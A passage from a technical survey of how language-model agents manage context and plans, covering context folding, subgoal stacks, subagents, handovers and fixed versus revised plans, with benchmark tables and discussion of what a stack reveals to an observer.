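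Sun and colleagues tested the method with a 36-billion-parameter model on 150 difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and 500 programming problems from SWE-Bench Verified. The agents that summarised or folded could hold 32,768 tokens at a time and use ten times as many in total. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

| Agent | Training | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
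| Keeps everything, up to 32,768 tokens | GRPO | 44.6% | 48.0% |
| Keeps everything, up to 327,680 tokens | GRPO | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summarises whenever the context is full | GRPO | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folds | None | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folds | GRPO | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folds | FoldGRPO | 62.0% | 58.0% |

A folding agent trained with FoldGRPO matched or beat an agent with ten times the context. Sun and colleagues argue that the end of a subtask is a better place to compress text than wherever the context fills up. After the same GRPO training, an agent that folded solved six more research questions and seven more programming problems than one that summarised, which is only weak evidence for the claim.

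Training the agent on when to fold changed its behaviour more clearly. On the research questions, ordinary training lengthened the main thread from about 12,200 tokens to 22,300 and reduced the share of tasks the agent finished within its limit from 81% to 74%. Training with FoldGRPO instead shortened the thread to about 7,800 tokens and raised that share to 94%.

The agent's use of branching also carried over to longer tasks. Sun and colleagues combined up to 50 easy questions into one task and removed the limit on branches. The agent had trained with at most ten branches but used an average of 32.6 when given 50 questions. Letting it run several branches at once did not improve its success rate, which was 61.3% on the standard research questions.

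### Who gets the credit for a good summary

An agent can fail because it chose a bad action or because an earlier summary left out something it needed. Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that methods such as Context-Folding don't separate these causes. If summaries make up 10% of the tokens, they receive only about 10% of the training signal, even though a single omission can ruin the rest of the attempt.

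Summaries can also make training unstable. The agent acts on summaries it wrote earlier, so any change in how it writes them also changes what it reads. Poor summaries can lead to failures, which make the training signal worse and may lead to even poorer summaries. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the states an agent visits already depend on its policy, but a language model that rewrites its own context can change what it observes much more abruptly. Shao and colleagues seem to overstate the difference when they say that summaries break an assumption of reinforcement learning by making the agent's observations depend on its policy.

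The method calculates separate updates for summaries and actions. A summary's reward rises by 0.2 if the agent used it in a successful attempt and falls by 0.2 if the agent wrote it before having any information to summarise. The method also stores the full history during training and penalises the agent if it would have acted differently after reading that history instead of the summary.

Without this second penalty, the model began to repeat itself after about 50 training steps, and training collapsed at step 173. With the penalty, training stayed stable, but each step took 934 seconds instead of 98. The penalty raised the share of exactly correct answers from 26.7% to 29.5% on one set of questions and lowered it from 29.2% to 29.0% on another.

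FoldGRPO answers part of the criticism because its penalties apply to particular tokens, but none of the penalties measures whether a return message contains what the main thread needs. FoldAct's reward isn't very precise either, because every summary the agent used in a successful attempt earns the same 0.2, even if it contributed nothing.

### What later designs keep

Three systems from 2026 allow nested subtasks. They differ in what they do with the text of a finished subtask and the text of the task waiting for it.

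| System | Suspended task | Finished subtask | Access to the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-Folding | Stays in full | The agent's return message | None |
| AdMem | Becomes a summary | A summary | None, but some lessons go into long-term memory |
| Hippocam | Stays at first, though older parts may become summaries | A summary written for the purposes still on the stack | A tool that retrieves it |
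| Spine | Stays in full | The agent's result | The program stores it, but has no command for reading it back |

The agent in *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds and concludes subgoals on a stack with a maximum depth of 3. It sees the full text of the current subgoal but only summaries of everything else, so it has to resume a suspended task from a summary. When the agent finishes a task, the program clears the stack and keeps only what was written to long-term memory.

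AdMem solved 441 of 707 tasks in eight test environments, compared with 388 for ReAct, an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and has no memory of earlier tasks. Wang and colleagues tested parts of the system separately on 20 text adventure games to find out where the gain came from.

| Version | Games completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8 | 40% |
| Stack and planning only | 8 | 46% |
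| Long-term memory only | 4 | 43% |
| Everything | 9 | 56% |

The stack and planning alone didn't help the agent complete more games, though it got a little further on average. Long-term memory alone made it complete fewer. The two worked better together. After two more rounds through the same games, the full system completed 12, compared with 6 for long-term memory alone. With only 20 games, even that difference could be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to know how much the stack contributed.

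### Keeping what the outer goals need

Hippocam (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, *Use and Disuse*, 2026) uses its stack to determine what to write in a summary. Each entry, called an "intent", records a purpose, the conditions for ending it, and the message where work on it began. Before each step, a separate language model reads the context and determines whether to open or close any intents.

When an intent ends, another model replaces its messages with a summary. This model can read the whole stack, including the purposes that remain. The summary keeps conclusions and the evidence for them, failures that the agent can learn from, and material that an outer intent may still need. In one case where the agent had to order a meal later, the summary kept the individual dishes, whereas a version that ignored the intents kept only the range in each category.

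The original messages remain below the summary in a tree. If the agent needs a detail that the summary leaves out, it can call a recall tool to open the summary, and then any summaries inside it, until it has found enough information.

Zeng and colleagues tested Hippocam on conversations that alternate between several tasks, so the agent had to keep returning to unfinished ones. Hippocam scored 88.7%, compared with 50.4% for Letta, an agent with a separate memory system, and 34.0% for HiAgent, which also summarises finished subgoals. The researchers then removed parts of Hippocam.

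| What they removed | Test | Full system | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the intents when writing summaries | Tasks one at a time | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| Use of the intents when writing summaries | Alternating tasks | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| The recall tool | Questions about changing facts in a long text | 41.0% | 27.0% |

The version that ignored the intents still had a stack and summarised at the same points, but it retained 63% of the irrelevant filler in the conversations, compared with 14% for the full system. A summary seems to work much better if the model writing it is given what the agent still has to do, especially when there are other tasks to return to. The recall test shows that even a well-written summary loses details that matter later.

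### Nested subtasks in Spine

*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed for long programming tasks. The agent uses "Open" to begin a subtask and "Close" to end it with a result. "Next" closes one subtask and opens another at the same level, while "Spawn" gives independent subtasks to other agents.

In one example, an agent is updating the parser of a program called Nushell and needs to check whether the code compiles. It opens a subtask for the check, reads the compiler's output and fixes the code. When the check passes, it closes the subtask with a short result. The result replaces all the text from the check, but the unfinished work on the parser stays in the context.

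Before each call to the model, the program goes through its record of the task and builds the context from three rules. It includes ordinary messages as they are, an open subtask's description, and only the result of a closed subtask. If Q is the text before the subtask, B the text of the subtask and μ its result, closing it changes the context from

Q, B to Q, μ

As in Context-Folding, Q doesn't change, so the model can reuse its stored computations for it. In the Nushell task, closing the parser subtask reduced the context from 65,815 tokens to 19,207.

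Xiang and colleagues compared the design with two reduced versions on three programming projects, with three runs of each. One version allowed only one level of subtasks. In the other, the program still kept track of subtasks, but the model couldn't see where they began or whether they were finished. The score rewards new functions that work and penalises damage to existing ones.

| Project | Full version | One level only | Boundaries hidden |
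|---|---|---|---|
| Navidrome | 36.4% for $42 | 28.6% for $53 | 29.0% for $61 |
| ripgrep | 72.4% for $35 | 66.8% for $41 | 67.2% for $46 |
| Element | 33.7% for $79 | 27.4% for $92 | 27.5% for $102 |

Across the three projects, the full version completed an average of 11.3 of the 38 milestones, compared with 8.0 with one level of subtasks and 6.7 with hidden boundaries. This is fairly direct evidence that nesting helps on long programming tasks. It also shows that the model has to be able to read the stack the program stores.

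On a larger set of 98 milestones, the agent with Spine completed 19. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which compresses its history when necessary, completed 14. A version of Context-Folding completed 13, but Xiang and colleagues used it without the special training that had accounted for much of its success.

They also give an example of how compressing unfinished work can go wrong. An agent using another method, AgentDiet, had read nine source files when the program replaced what it had read with a summary. It then reread parts of seven of the files, and later went back to seven again. Like the students who returned to an interrupted puzzle, it needed time to recover its place, but it could do so only by rereading.

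### Subagents and the cost of repeating information

Another way to keep a subtask's text out of the main context is to give the subtask to a "subagent", a separate copy of the model with its own context. The main agent receives only the answer. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence et al., 2026) compares this with the usual way of using "skills", which are packages of instructions and other files for particular kinds of work. Normally an agent loads a skill's instructions into its own context and follows them there. With a subagent, the instructions and the work both stay in the subagent's context.

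Unlike a branch in Context-Folding, a subagent can't see what the main agent has read, so the main agent has to write down everything the subagent needs. Suppose the main context contains 20,000 tokens and the agent has three subtasks, each requiring 15,000 tokens of work. If the main agent does everything itself, its context grows to 65,000 tokens. If it instead writes a 2,000-token brief for each subagent and gets a 1,000-token answer back, its context reaches only 29,000 tokens and each subagent's reaches 17,000. But the four contexts hold 80,000 tokens in total, because each brief and answer appears twice.

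Piriyakulkij and colleagues compared loading a skill into the main context with using a subagent on 64 long tasks from a benchmark called SkillsBench. The benchmark's own skill packages rarely specify their inputs or outputs. With these packages, loading the skill into the main context worked as well as a subagent or better for every model. The researchers then used language models to write new packages from successful attempts at the tasks, describing each package's inputs, output and the steps in between. With the new packages, subagents did better, and smaller models gained the most.

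The parts of these descriptions correspond roughly to the parts of an option: the required inputs to the initiation set, the instructions to the policy, and the expected output to the termination condition. They specify what the main agent must hand over and what it will get back, so it doesn't need the details of how the subagent did the work.

For stronger models such as GPT-5.3 Codex, subagents reduced the size of the largest context on more than 80% of tasks. They also worked better when Piriyakulkij and colleagues filled the context with descriptions of irrelevant tools. But they used substantially more tokens overall because of the repeated information. Since the new packages came from successful attempts at the same tasks, the results don't show how well an agent could divide up an unfamiliar task.

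Xiang and colleagues measured this overhead. In their programming test, an agent that gave every subtask to a subagent completed 17 of the 98 milestones for $1,750. With Spine, a single agent that opened and closed its own subtasks completed 19 for $461. The system with subagents called the model 32,650 times, compared with 8,792 for Spine. In one milestone, the main agent tried to create 14 subagents and made 12 calls only to wait for them. Separate agents make more sense for subtasks that can run at the same time than for a subtask whose parent can only wait.

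### Handing over the rest of the task

An agent doesn't need to return to a task if it gives all its remaining work to another agent. This is like a "tail call" in programming, which a function makes as its last step. The caller will only pass on the answer, so the computer can discard the caller's stack entry before the call begins.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness as a Language*, use this to keep an agent going long after its context is full. In their system, JAZ, the agent acts by writing Python code. It can start another agent with a function called "invoke", and its whole history is available to the code as a variable. When the context is nearly full, the following happens:

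1. The program warns the agent and shows it a template for handing over.
2. The agent calls "invoke" with the original task, a summary of its progress, the next steps, and a reference to the full history.
3. The new agent starts with a nearly empty context and carries on. If it needs an old detail, it can search the history with code instead of reading all of it.
4. When the new agent finishes, the old one returns its answer unchanged.

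The parcel robot could work this way too. It would hand over the whole remaining job of fetching the key, unlocking the door and reaching the parcel, instead of pausing at the door while a subtask fetches the key. The list of next steps must then include what a stack would have stored in its lower entries. If the robot leaves the parcel off the list, there is no suspended goal from which it can recover that step.

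Li and colleagues tested JAZ on StuLife, a simulated academic year with 1,284 tasks in sequence. A run takes 7,000 to 8,000 interactions, far more than fit in the model's context. JAZ passed 73% of a set of 207 tasks that depend on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. Letta, which uses a specialised memory system, passed between 62% and 67% of them at three to five times the cost.

A third agent passed 39%. It ran on the same program and could also start subagents, but its code could not read the original prompt or the history. Most of JAZ's advantage over this agent therefore seems to come from being able to look up the exact text of earlier work. The timing of JAZ's handovers had little to do with subgoals, because the warning depends on how full the context is and can arrive in the middle of a subtask.

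## Direct tests of fixed and changing plans in language-model agents

To find out whether an agent should revise its plan, researchers can give one language model the same tasks and change only how it makes and revises plans. In practice, they usually also change the number of attempts, the number of calls to the model or the wording of its instructions. These differences can affect the results as much as the planning method does.

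### Decomposing a step only after it fails

*ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test. Its agent first attempts the whole task. If the agent reports failure, a planner breaks the task into three to five steps, and the agent attempts each step in the same way, down to a maximum depth. Like the robot with the stack, it adds a level only when something goes wrong.

With GPT-3.5, ADaPT completed 71.6% of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. ReAct, which acts step by step without a separate plan, and an agent that never revised its initial plan each completed 43.3%. The fixed plan did worse than ReAct in an online shop, where the scores were 44% for ADaPT, 32% for ReAct and 17% for the fixed plan.

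ADaPT also called the model more often than the fixed planner did, but the extra calls alone don't explain the gain. ReAct reached only 47.8% on ALFWorld when Prasad and colleagues let it retry whole tasks with a similar number of calls to ADaPT's.

### ReCAP's lists

Zhang and colleagues' ReCAP plans without waiting for a failure and revises its plan after every step, even a single action. The model starts with the first subtask on its list. If that subtask is too big for one action, the model breaks it into a list of smaller subtasks. The program later returns the rest of the original list, along with the model's latest reasoning, for the model to revise. All levels of the plan share one context.

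Suppose the parcel robot's list is "open the door, walk to the parcel". Opening the door takes several actions, so the model writes a lower list, "walk to the door, turn the handle". When the handle doesn't turn, the model revises this list to "fetch the key, return, unlock". Once the door is open, the program restores "walk to the parcel". If somebody opens the door while the robot is fetching the key, the model can empty the lower list the next time it revises it.

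If the list were not restored, the original plan could disappear during a long subtask, because the program drops the oldest messages once the context exceeds a set limit, typically 64 exchanges.

Zhang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt per task. They used GPT-4o for everything except the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, where they used GPT-4.1. Robotouille is a cooking simulation whose recipes take 10 to 82 actions to complete without mistakes.

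| Test | ReCAP | ADaPT | ReAct | All actions written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 91.0% | | 84.0% | |
| Robotouille, actions finish at once | 70.0% | 40.0% | 38.0% | 12.0% |
| Robotouille, some actions take time | 53.0% | 14.0% | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 44.8% | | 39.6% | |

The plan in the last column is the purest fixed plan in any of these experiments. It did very badly, which isn't surprising for such long recipes, because a single wrong action can spoil the whole list.

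ReAct often failed by repeating itself. In one run, it kept putting an onion on top of a lettuce on the cutting board and taking the onion off again. ReCAP moved the lettuce to a table and continued. ReCAP's advantage also held for five models on three of the recipes, with gains of 23 to 30 percentage points. On FEVER, where an agent has at most ten actions to check each claim, the two agents tied at 63.5%, so ReCAP's advantage seems to depend on task length.

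It is less clear which part of ReCAP helps. Zhang and colleagues varied the design on a single recipe, a cheeseburger.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full version | 80% |
| At most 5 levels | 70% |
| At most 4 levels | 60% |
| At most 3 levels | 10% |
| At most 2 levels | 0% |
| Model writes no thoughts | 60% |
| Program restores the names of subtasks without the reasoning | 55% |

The agent clearly needed several levels, although a low limit on levels may have stopped it before it reached actions it could carry out. The evidence on what to restore is weaker. Zhang and colleagues treat 60% as comparable to the full version and 55% as a significant drop, but these results are only five percentage points apart. They don't report a version that leaves out the parent's list altogether. ReCAP's program also repeats the rules of the environment every ten calls and gives the model hints after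 an impossible action, which could help with any kind of plan.

ReCAP is also expensive. The 134 ALFWorld tasks cost $118.40 with ReCAP and $37.89 with ReAct, so ReAct could have tried each task three times for the same money. One ReCAP attempt at the cheeseburger task took about 75 calls and cost $7.77.

### Four ways of planning

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), Oota, Herrera and colleagues compared four planning modes, each with its own program for carrying out the plan.

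| Mode | How the agent works |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Writes a complete list, then takes the steps in order without revising the list |
| Sequential | Writes a short list, takes one step, then revises the rest or stops |
| Hierarchical | Divides the task into subgoals, and these into smaller ones, up to three levels deep |
| Search | Writes up to four competing plans, tries each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the best result |

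Of these modes, the hierarchical agent comes closest to a subgoal stack that grows at obstacles, but it divides up a subgoal on reaching it, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Like PRS, it leaves the details of later subgoals open.

Oota and colleagues tested each of three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) on ALFWorld, SWE-bench Verified, and two sets of website tasks, Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204). They ran most experiments three times and allowed at most 24 steps in the environment.

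They also ran ReAct in two versions. One had no explicit plan. In the other, the model chose a mode and wrote a plan, and the program added that plan to the ordinary ReAct agent's context but didn't force the agent to follow it.

### How often agents kept to their plans

Oota and colleagues checked whether the ReAct agent with a plan had carried out every declared step in order, allowing for other actions in between. Their summary gives a rate of about 22% to 45% for ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, but leaves out Gemma's 12% on SWE-bench. The table gives the range across the three models.

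| Test | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

Some decline is inevitable because a longer plan has more steps to miss. If an agent follows each step with the same probability, doubling the length of the plan squares the agent's chance of following the whole plan. This accounts for most of the fall on Mind2Web. Agents followed 32% of plans of four or five steps, which predicts a rate of about 10% for plans twice as long, and the actual rate was 9% to 13%. On ALFWorld, the same calculation predicts 14% to 25%, but the agents almost never followed such long plans. The limit of 24 steps may be partly responsible.

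The check is also uncertain. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on only 71. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and the program's agreement with each of them was about the same. The check also counts a plan as broken if the agent sensibly skips a step it turns out not to need. A low score therefore shows that the plan is a poor guide to what the agent will do, but not that the agent was wrong to depart from it.

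### Every task in every mode

Oota and colleagues then ran every task in each of the four modes, regardless of which mode the model would have chosen. This is the most direct comparison of fixed and changing plans. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Test and model | ReAct, no plan | ReAct with a plan | Fixed | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 | 91.8 |
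| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5 | 54.0 | 55.0 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 79.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 11.2 | 15.3 | 51.5 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 49.5 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9 | 22.3 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 33.0 | 29.6 |
| SWE-bench, Gemma | 12.7 | 12.6 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 21.1 |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 | 58.0 |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2 | 33.8 | 36.4 | 31.5 | 39.5 | 57.7 |
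| WebArena, Gemma | 31.8 | 30.4 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| Mind2Web, Qwen | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Mind2Web, Gemma | 5.1 | 4.3 | 14.7 | 11.4 | 8.3 | 8.6 |

Revising the plan after each step helped only slightly on average. The sequential agent beat the fixed one in seven of the twelve comparisons, and it averaged one percentage point higher across all twelve. It did better with all three models on ALFWorld, where the agent starts without knowing where things are. With DeepSeek, it also did slightly better on the other three tests. But with Qwen and Gemma, the fixed agent did better on both SWE-bench and Mind2Web. Perhaps these two models made good plans worse by revising them.

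The hierarchical agent beat both the fixed and the sequential agent with every model on ALFWorld, SWE-bench and WebArena, but lost to both with every model on Mind2Web. On the three tests it won, it led the fixed agent by about 3 to 28 points. So delaying the details of a plan seems to help more than rewriting its remaining steps, at least in these designs.

Simply putting a plan in the context had little effect on ReAct's score, changing it by between −2.4 and +4.4 points and improving it in only half of the comparisons.

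### What else differed between the modes

Some of these differences may come from the instructions. On ALFWorld and SWE-bench, Oota and colleagues told the model carrying out a fixed or hierarchical plan to treat each step as a hint and ignore it if it didn't suit the task. They didn't tell the sequential agent this. The "fixed" agent therefore had more explicit permission than the sequential agent to depart from its steps, although it couldn't change the list. This could explain why the fixed plan beat the sequential one with two models on SWE-bench, but the sequential agent still won on ALFWorld.

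The SWE-bench agents also couldn't run tests on the code. An agent that revises its plan after each step needs informative results, and a failed test is one of the most useful a programmer can get. Revision might help more in ordinary programming work, where agents can usually run tests.

According to Oota and colleagues, the four dedicated programs preserve the structure of a plan by design. The programs do hand out the steps in the planned order, but they don't ensure that the agent completes them. With DeepSeek and Qwen on SWE-bench, the fixed agent completed about 30% of its planned steps and finished the whole plan in 1% of tasks. It still solved 37% of the tasks with DeepSeek and 30% with Qwen, so it often fixed the bug without finishing its plan.

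The hierarchical and search agents also generally called the model more often and produced more text than the others. More text didn't always bring more success. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek and Qwen, the search agent used fewer tokens than the hierarchical agent and succeeded more often. Still, Oota and colleagues didn't give the fixed agent as many calls as the hierarchical one, so extra computation may explain part of the hierarchical agent's lead.

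Search also has the advantage of trying about three plans per task and keeping one result. To test the effect of this advantage, Oota and colleagues ran ReAct three times on each task and had the same kind of judge choose one result.

| Test and model | ReAct, one run | ReAct, judge's choice of three | ReAct, any of three succeeds | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% | 91.8% |
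| ALFWorld, Qwen | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 40.0% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% | 29.6% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| WebArena, Qwen | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% | 57.7% |

Repeated attempts explain the whole advantage of search over ReAct on SWE-bench, but not on ALFWorld, where search did better even when ReAct was credited with every task that at least one of its three runs solved. Search may have no advantage over the hierarchical agent on ALFWorld, though, since at least one of DeepSeek's three hierarchical attempts succeeded on 96.3% of the tasks.

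Search also starts each attempt in a fresh copy of the environment. A programming agent can do this by copying the code, but a robot that has walked to the wrong room can't. Search relies on being able to undo mistakes, as STRIPS can when it searches its model of the world.

### The gain from a matching program

Oota and colleagues report that DeepSeek succeeded more often when a matching program carried out its plans. On ALFWorld, its success rate rose from 0.48 to 0.92, and on SWE-bench Verified, it went from 0.36 up to 0.44. The lower rates are for ReAct with a plan, and the higher rates are for the mode that turned out best on each benchmark, which was search on ALFWorld and hierarchical on SWE-bench. When the model chose a mode for each task in advance, it scored 0.72 on ALFWorld and 0.415 on SWE-bench. Most of the ALFWorld gain depends on the mode, since the fixed plan with its own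 program reached only 0.56.

The models chose modes poorly. Oota and colleagues compared each model's choices with the same choices shuffled at random among the tasks. The real choices did not do reliably better in any of the ten combinations of model and test. With DeepSeek on ALFWorld, they did slightly worse, at 72.1% against the 74.5% expected from shuffling. Letting the model reason at length before choosing gave no consistent improvement. Giving it eight worked examples helped in most cases, by up to 16 points.

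Even choosing the best mode for every task might not help much, because most of the apparent benefit could come from having several attempts. For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, at least one of the four modes succeeded on 95.3% of tasks, but at least one of three runs of search alone succeeded on 97.8%.

The experiment also weakens one argument for settling a plan early, which is that someone can check it before the agent acts. On ALFWorld, a language model rated each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing how it turned out. The ratings barely correlated with success (−0.06 to 0.18). Search had the lowest-rated plans and the highest success rate with both DeepSeek and Qwen. However, most plans scored well, which left little variation in the ratings to correlate with success, and a person or a stronger model might judge plans better.

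### Learning when to plan again

An agent can revise its plan at some steps and keep it at others. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) studies how often it should revise. In the experiments, the model can write a new plan before its next action or continue with the old one, which stays in its context.

If c is the context, p the current plan and p′ a new one, the expected benefit of planning again is

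A(c) = E[V(c, p′) − V(c, p)]

where V is the reward the agent can expect with each plan, and the average is over the plans it might write. The agent should plan only if this exceeds the cost, which includes the text it has to write, the delay, and the harm from changing its mind too often. The rule is close to the one for options with a deliberation cost. The agent doesn't calculate either side, but Paglieri and colleagues train it with rewards so that it learns to act as if it did.

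The first experiments used untrained models that planned at fixed intervals. The tests were Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off creatures, and a search through a network of points where the agent could see only those nearby. Llama 3.3 70B did best in both when it planned at intermediate intervals. In the network, the agent that planned at every step backtracked most often, as one would expect from an agent that keeps reconsidering. An agent that never planned also backtracked a lot.

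They then trained the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on Crafter. It first imitated 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps, and then learned from rewards. For comparison, they trained other copies to act without plans, and some without the imitation stage.

| Model | When it plans | Average reward | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untrained | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
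| 70B, untrained | Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70B, untrained | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8B, rewards only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| 8B, rewards only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8B, imitation and rewards | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8B, imitation and rewards | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The trained agent that chose when to plan did slightly better than the best version of the larger model, with 85% less text. Without the imitation stage, the freedom to plan made the agent worse. When Paglieri and colleagues prompted untrained models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never.

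These results show that a trained agent benefits from being able to plan, but not that choosing when to plan is better than planning at fixed intervals. Testing that would require training an 8B agent to plan at a fixed interval, such as every four steps, and Paglieri and colleagues report no such agent. They do have some evidence that the trained agent's timing improved. Another language model judged that the agent carried out 20% of its plans within 15 steps and replaced another 41% for a good reason, such as the appearance of a monster. After imitation alone, the figures were 16% and 35%.

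The agent also came to depend less on written plans. When Paglieri and colleagues added a penalty for each token of a plan, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, and its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had learned to do much of the planning without writing it down.

Results with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, were mixed. On Crafter, planning at every step clearly hurt it, partly because it confused the plan markers with the ones it normally uses for its own reasoning. The researchers had switched that reasoning off. In the network search, it did best when it never planned or planned about once, at the start. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy to need a plan. The best interval between plans probably depends on how hard the task is for the model, so an interval that suited Llama in 2025 may be too short for a more capable model on the same task.

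## What the stack tells an observer

Suppose three robots stand on the same square, 3 steps from the key and 3 steps from the locked door. The first has the list "fetch the key, return to the door, unlock it, walk through". The second has a subgoal stack. The third chooses afresh at every step using accurate values. Someone must have put it there, because at the locked door it would have chosen the corridor over the key. All three are about to step towards the key, but a person who can read their memories learns something different from each.

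| Question | Fixed plan | Stack | Flat policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the robot doing now? | Fetching the key | Getting the key in hand | Stepping towards the key, worth −11, because turning back is worth −12 |
| What will it do afterwards? | Return, unlock, walk through | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Why does it want the key? | Not recorded | To open the door, so that it can reach the parcel | Not recorded |
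| What could a person check before it set off? | Every step | The goal "parcel reached" | The preferred action in any state |

Only the fixed plan lets a person object to a later step before the robot moves. The subgoal stack is more useful for correcting the robot while it is carrying out the task, because it shows which errands are no longer needed when something changes. A system like RAE combines the two and can provide both kinds of information.

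An observer can still learn about a flat policy by running it forward in a simulator. If they open the door in the simulation and the robot turns back, this shows that it was going for the key to open the door. But this method takes an accurate simulator and a separate experiment for each possible purpose, whereas someone with access to a stack can read the purpose directly from it.

### Do stated subgoals help people?

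*Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022) tested whether knowing an action's purpose helps people judge it. In its experiments, 105 people worked on a restaurant planning task with a program that sometimes recommended poor actions. Some people saw only the recommended action. Others also saw either the subgoal it served or an explanation of how it made later actions possible. The comparison is roughly between what a list records and what a stack records.

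People who saw the subgoals avoided more of the bad recommendations and performed better than both other groups. They also did better after the program stopped giving advice, so they seem to have learned something about the task. This is good evidence that purposes are useful to people. However, the recommendations came from a planner whose subgoals had a known connection to its actions, and people judged advice rather than predicting what an agent would do.

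People can also infer subgoals without labels. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) describes simulated warehouse jobs in which people correctly worked out from a worker's behaviour which items it had to deliver. Observers need to see enough behaviour to do this, though, and the three robots above would look identical for at least their next step.

The closest evidence on prediction comes from *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024), which used a neural network as the observer instead of a person. The agents played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The observer had to predict an agent's next five actions and got credit only if all five were right.

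MuZero is an agent that searches through simulated moves before acting. The observer was right about it 40% of the time when given only the current position and action, and 87% of the time when also given the simulated sequence that MuZero had explored most. MuZero searches again at every step and can abandon that sequence, so a plan can be informative without being binding. MuZero differs from the language-model agents that often departed from their declared plans, because its search directly determines its action, while a written plan is only one of the things that can influence a language model.

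Access to the internal activity of agents without explicit plans made them only moderately easier to predict. It helped somewhat even with an agent that showed no sign of planning, so the improvement doesn't prove that an agent has a hidden plan. The activity may just represent the puzzle in a form that is easier to learn from.

### When a subtask doesn't match its name

A stack entry can mislead an observer if the agent has learned the wrong behaviour for it. Suppose a designer names a subtask "key in hand" but gives the robot a pseudo-reward for being next to the key, because that is easier to detect. The robot may learn to walk up to the key and stop. Its stack would still contain "key in hand", and nothing in the entry would reveal the mistake.

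Sometimes the reward is reasonable but the agent doesn't learn the subtask. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft II with Human Expertise in Subgoals Selection*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2020) divided a small strategy game into named subtasks, each with its own reward. The agent had to learn to build supply depots, then build barracks, and then train soldiers called marines. Training moved to the next subtask when the agent's average reward reached a threshold, or when the current subtask had used up its share of the training data, even if the agent hadn't learned it.

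The best of five agents scored 6.7 on average in the full game, and the worst scored barely 0.1. In the worst agent, the subtask "BuildBarracks" built barracks only occasionally, by chance, and the agent couldn't train marines without them. The names helped Xu and colleagues find the fault because they could look at a separate learning curve for each subtask, though they saw the failure in the curve rather than in the name. They didn't test whether the subtasks helped anybody else understand the agent.

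### Subgoals without names

Many learned subgoals have no name at all. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent with two parts, a "manager" that sets subgoals and a "worker" that chooses actions. The manager represents the state of the game as a list of numbers, s, whose meaning it learns during training. Its subgoal g is a direction in which these numbers should change. The worker's reward for following the subgoals is

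rᴵ = (1/c) Σ cos(s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i})

where the sum runs over the last c steps, with c = 10 in the experiments. The cosine is 1 if the state has moved in exactly the requested direction, 0 if it has moved at right angles to it, and −1 if it has moved the opposite way.

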